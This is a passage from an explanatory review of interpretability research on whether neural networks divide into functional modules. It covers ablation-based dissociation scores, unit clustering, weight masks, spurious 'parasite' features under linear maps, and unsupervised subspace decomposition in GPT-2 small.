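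In one experiment, networks received moving coloured stimuli and a cue indicating whether to judge the motion or the colour. They were 87.2% accurate on both tasks. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour block lowered it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. $D$ is the smaller intended drop (0.314) minus the larger unintended drop (0.036), or about 0.28. Since guessing gives 50%, $D$ could be at most about 0.37 here. Permutations and rotations scored close to zero in these networks, so the separation appeared only with a general linear map.

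The main experiment used networks of 256 recurrent units trained on 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks, responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus units, whose activations are never negative, and others used tanh units, whose activations lie between −1 and 1.

| Type of unit | $D$, single units | $D$, after rotation | $D$, after a linear map |
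|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The single-unit scores come from assigning units to tasks by how much their activity varied in each. A search for a better division of the tanh units reached only 0.08. The score of 0.00 means that removing units did at least as much unintended damage as intended damage, not that removing them had no effect.

A rotation is one kind of linear map, so the best linear map can't be worse than the best rotation. But the softplus score fell from 0.73 with rotations to 0.70 with general linear maps, so the search does not always find the best map.

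Saha and colleagues did not measure $Q$ or cluster the wiring. But clustering the wiring also puts whole units into groups, so if no division of the units separates two tasks, no clustering can either, however few connections run between the groups. This may partly explain why modules in earlier cases looked unspecialized, although nobody has tested those networks for rotated functions.

It is less clear why softplus units line up with tasks and tanh units do not. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* proposes that networks give variables separate units when the combinations of values that occur are sufficiently spread out, rather than when the variables are statistically independent. In some networks, the wiring can be informative. *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (2023) reports boundaries that neatly divide neurons by role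 and, in feed-forward networks, can be inferred from the weights.

### Finding information without showing its use

Saha and colleagues also studied pretrained vision and language models, but the evidence there is weaker. They describe the functions in these models as separating under ablation in their abstract, although their experiments measured retrieval. They did not test whether removing a block made the model lose an ability, but they suggest this as a next step.

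For vision, they took 100 scenes and redrew each in 100 artistic styles. They trained a content block to place images of the same scene close together and a style block to do the same for images in the same style. They then looked up each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, an image's neighbours shared its style 16.1 times as often in the style block as in the content block, and shared its scene 5.3 times as often in the content block as in the style block. With permutations, both ratios were close to 1. The method mostly failed on ResNets, a family of convolutional networks.

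For language, one block had to retrieve sentences with the same meaning, and the other, sentences with the same grammatical template. General linear maps and rotations again separated the two much better than permutations did. Retrieving by meaning may have been easier because paraphrases often share words, while sentences with the same template had few words in common.

Like Béna and Goodman's retrained readouts, retrieval can detect information that the model never uses. In the motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion, and another for colour. These directions accounted for 77% and 76% of the variation, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Good prediction alone therefore does not show that the network needs a direction.

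### Grouping units by input or by output

Even when researchers analyze whole units, the modules they find depend on how they group the units. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. They grouped the units in each layer by similarity of function, using the same formula for $Q$ but with similarities in place of connections.

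Researchers tried eight measures of similarity between a network's units. Four were based on inputs, such as whether two units' activations rise and fall together across images. The other four were based on outputs, such as whether changing one unit affects the network's answer in a similar way to changing the other. Measures of the same kind usually agreed about which units belonged together, but input-based and output-based clusters had little in common. Untrained networks already showed this disagreement, and training reduced it only slightly.

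Suppose, for instance, that a layer has four units:

| Unit | Responds to | Raises the score of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a loop | 6 |
| 2 | a loop | 9 |
| 3 | a straight stroke | 6 |
| 4 | a straight stroke | 9 |

Grouping by input puts units 1 and 2 together because both detect loops, while grouping by output puts units 1 and 3 together because both support 6. Both descriptions are true, and both groupings can have the same $Q$, so a researcher can't use $Q$ to decide which grouping to call the network's modules.

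The scores were also misleading. Lange and colleagues expected dropout to lower $Q$ by spreading functions over many units, but it raised $Q$ more than any other method they tried because groups of units became near-copies of one another. They expected an L1 penalty on the weights to help by making the network sparser, but its effect was weak.

### Clusters compared with random groups

A year earlier, Hod and colleagues had asked whether clusters perform distinct sub-tasks that a person could understand. Checking this directly would have required people to inspect every cluster, so they compared clusters with random groups using two indirect measures. They tested whether removing a cluster lowers accuracy and whether its units respond to related things.

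Unusually many clusters were important, but in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and clustered by their weights, removing the typical cluster did only about half as much damage as removing a random group. Most of these clusters mattered little, but a few were crucial. Clusters based on weights did about as well overall as clusters based on activations, so the wiring contained some information about function.

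In a simpler test, Hod and colleagues trained networks on images made of two half-width digits, with the last digit of their sum as the answer. Nearly all the clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image. This division makes sense, but for clusters based on weights it partly repeats what the wiring already shows, because first-layer units connect directly to the pixels. They describe their method as a way to find clusters worth investigating, since it doesn't identify what sub-task a cluster performs.

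### Two copies of the same adder

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules among weights instead of units. They argue that units are little more than wires, and that two functions can share a unit while using different weights. Their weight masks, which Béna and Goodman later adopted, keep only the weights a trained network needs for one sub-task. Inverting a mask removes those weights and leaves the rest.

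They wanted to know whether networks use separate weights for different functions and reuse the same weights for repeated ones. To test reuse, they trained networks to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The two additions had separate inputs and outputs, but one adder could have handled both. A recurrent network that received both pairs together gave these results:

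| Weights removed | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those kept for $a+b$ | 2% | 100% |
| Those kept for $c+d$ | 99% | 2% |

The network had learned addition twice, once for each pair of numbers. Presenting one pair at a time, so that it could have reused an adder, made little difference. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks to either add or multiply the same inputs, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers. They concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. To reuse an adder, a network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format, and they suggest that ordinary networks find this hard to learn.

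The table also shows a limit of double dissociation. The two adders would score 0.97 under Saha and colleagues' formula, close to a perfect separation, although they do the same job. A high score shows that two tasks rely on separate parts, but it doesn't show whether those parts compute different things.

Csordás and colleagues also found weights in CIFAR-10 networks that seemed to serve only one class. When they trained a mask on images from the other nine classes, accuracy dropped sharply on the missing class but changed little on the rest. Without the weights specific to airplanes, for example, the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues' clusters of units, by contrast, were generally no more class-specific than random groups. The two teams studied different networks, and their methods could find different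 kinds of parts. The masks may also exaggerate the effect, because when the training images include no airplanes, suppressing the answer "airplane" can only improve training performance.

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) later used pruning to test whether networks solve complex tasks by combining modular solutions to simpler ones, and reported evidence that they do.

### Do the labels create the categories?

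Saha and colleagues' maps and Csordás and colleagues' masks both start from sub-tasks that a person has named. One could object that the human categories come from the labels, and that a flexible enough method will find any sub-task a person specifies.

This is true if the map can take any form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that unrestricted maps can match nearly any network to any algorithm, even if the network can't do the task. Saha and colleagues allow only linear maps, and their controls suggest that these cannot separate arbitrary categories. In the motion-and-colour networks, the average score was 0.261 with the correct labels, 0.010 with shuffled labels, and 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts. Tasks that share most of their computation didn't separate either. For example, the score was at most 0.05 for comparing two stimuli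 and comparing them after a delay.

A network can fail to support the division that labels propose, but a division can also pass a test for the wrong reason. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. A linear map can combine this unused unit with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping the combined value between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes the verb, as if the model used gender to choose between "is" and "are". They also found such false features in practice when they used linear maps on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

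Their experiments swapped values between inputs. Saha and colleagues instead set blocks to zero, but a shearing map can cause a similar problem there. Suppose $g$ is the unused gender unit and $n$ controls the verb, and each is either 1 or −1. A map could use the coordinates $g$ and $n-2g$. Setting the first to zero while keeping the second fixed changes $n$ to $n-2g$, whose sign depends only on gender. The model would then choose the wrong verb half the time, which would make gender look essential to choosing the verb even though the model never used it for that.

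Shuffled labels don't rule this out, because it can only happen with a direction that encodes the label. The motion-and-colour networks had such directions, which predicted the stimulus well, but removing them had little effect. Saha and colleagues also saved the version of each map that scored best on an estimate of the dissociation, which could favour maps that produce the expected damage for the wrong reason. The tanh result after rotation is somewhat safer because a rotation can't shear, though Sutter and colleagues warn that rotations can also produce false features.

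Finding the directions without labels answers the objection more directly. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, start from the idea that some features exclude one another. If the previous word is "the", it can't also be "cat". Such features can share a subspace, a set of directions treated as one part, because only one of them is active at a time. They rotate a model's activations and divide them into subspaces so that each activation lies as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each subspace. They then merge subspaces that still carry much information about each other.

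They tested the result on GPT-2 small, using circuits that earlier researchers had worked out. They replaced the activations in one subspace at a time with those from an input that differed in one respect, such as the previous word, and measured how concentrated the effect was. A score of 0 means all subspaces had equal effects, and a score near 1 means one subspace had nearly all the effect. Averaged over five tests and three ways of scoring them, their method reached 0.71, compared with 0.21 for random rotations and 0.56 for the best alternative. But on the raw effects, that alternative did better in two of the five tests.

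The labels were not used to form these subspaces, so the match with known circuits is good evidence that some human categories correspond to real divisions inside the model. But people still chose which circuits to test and had to interpret the subspaces afterwards. Huang and Hahn found many, but not all, of the subspaces interpretable.
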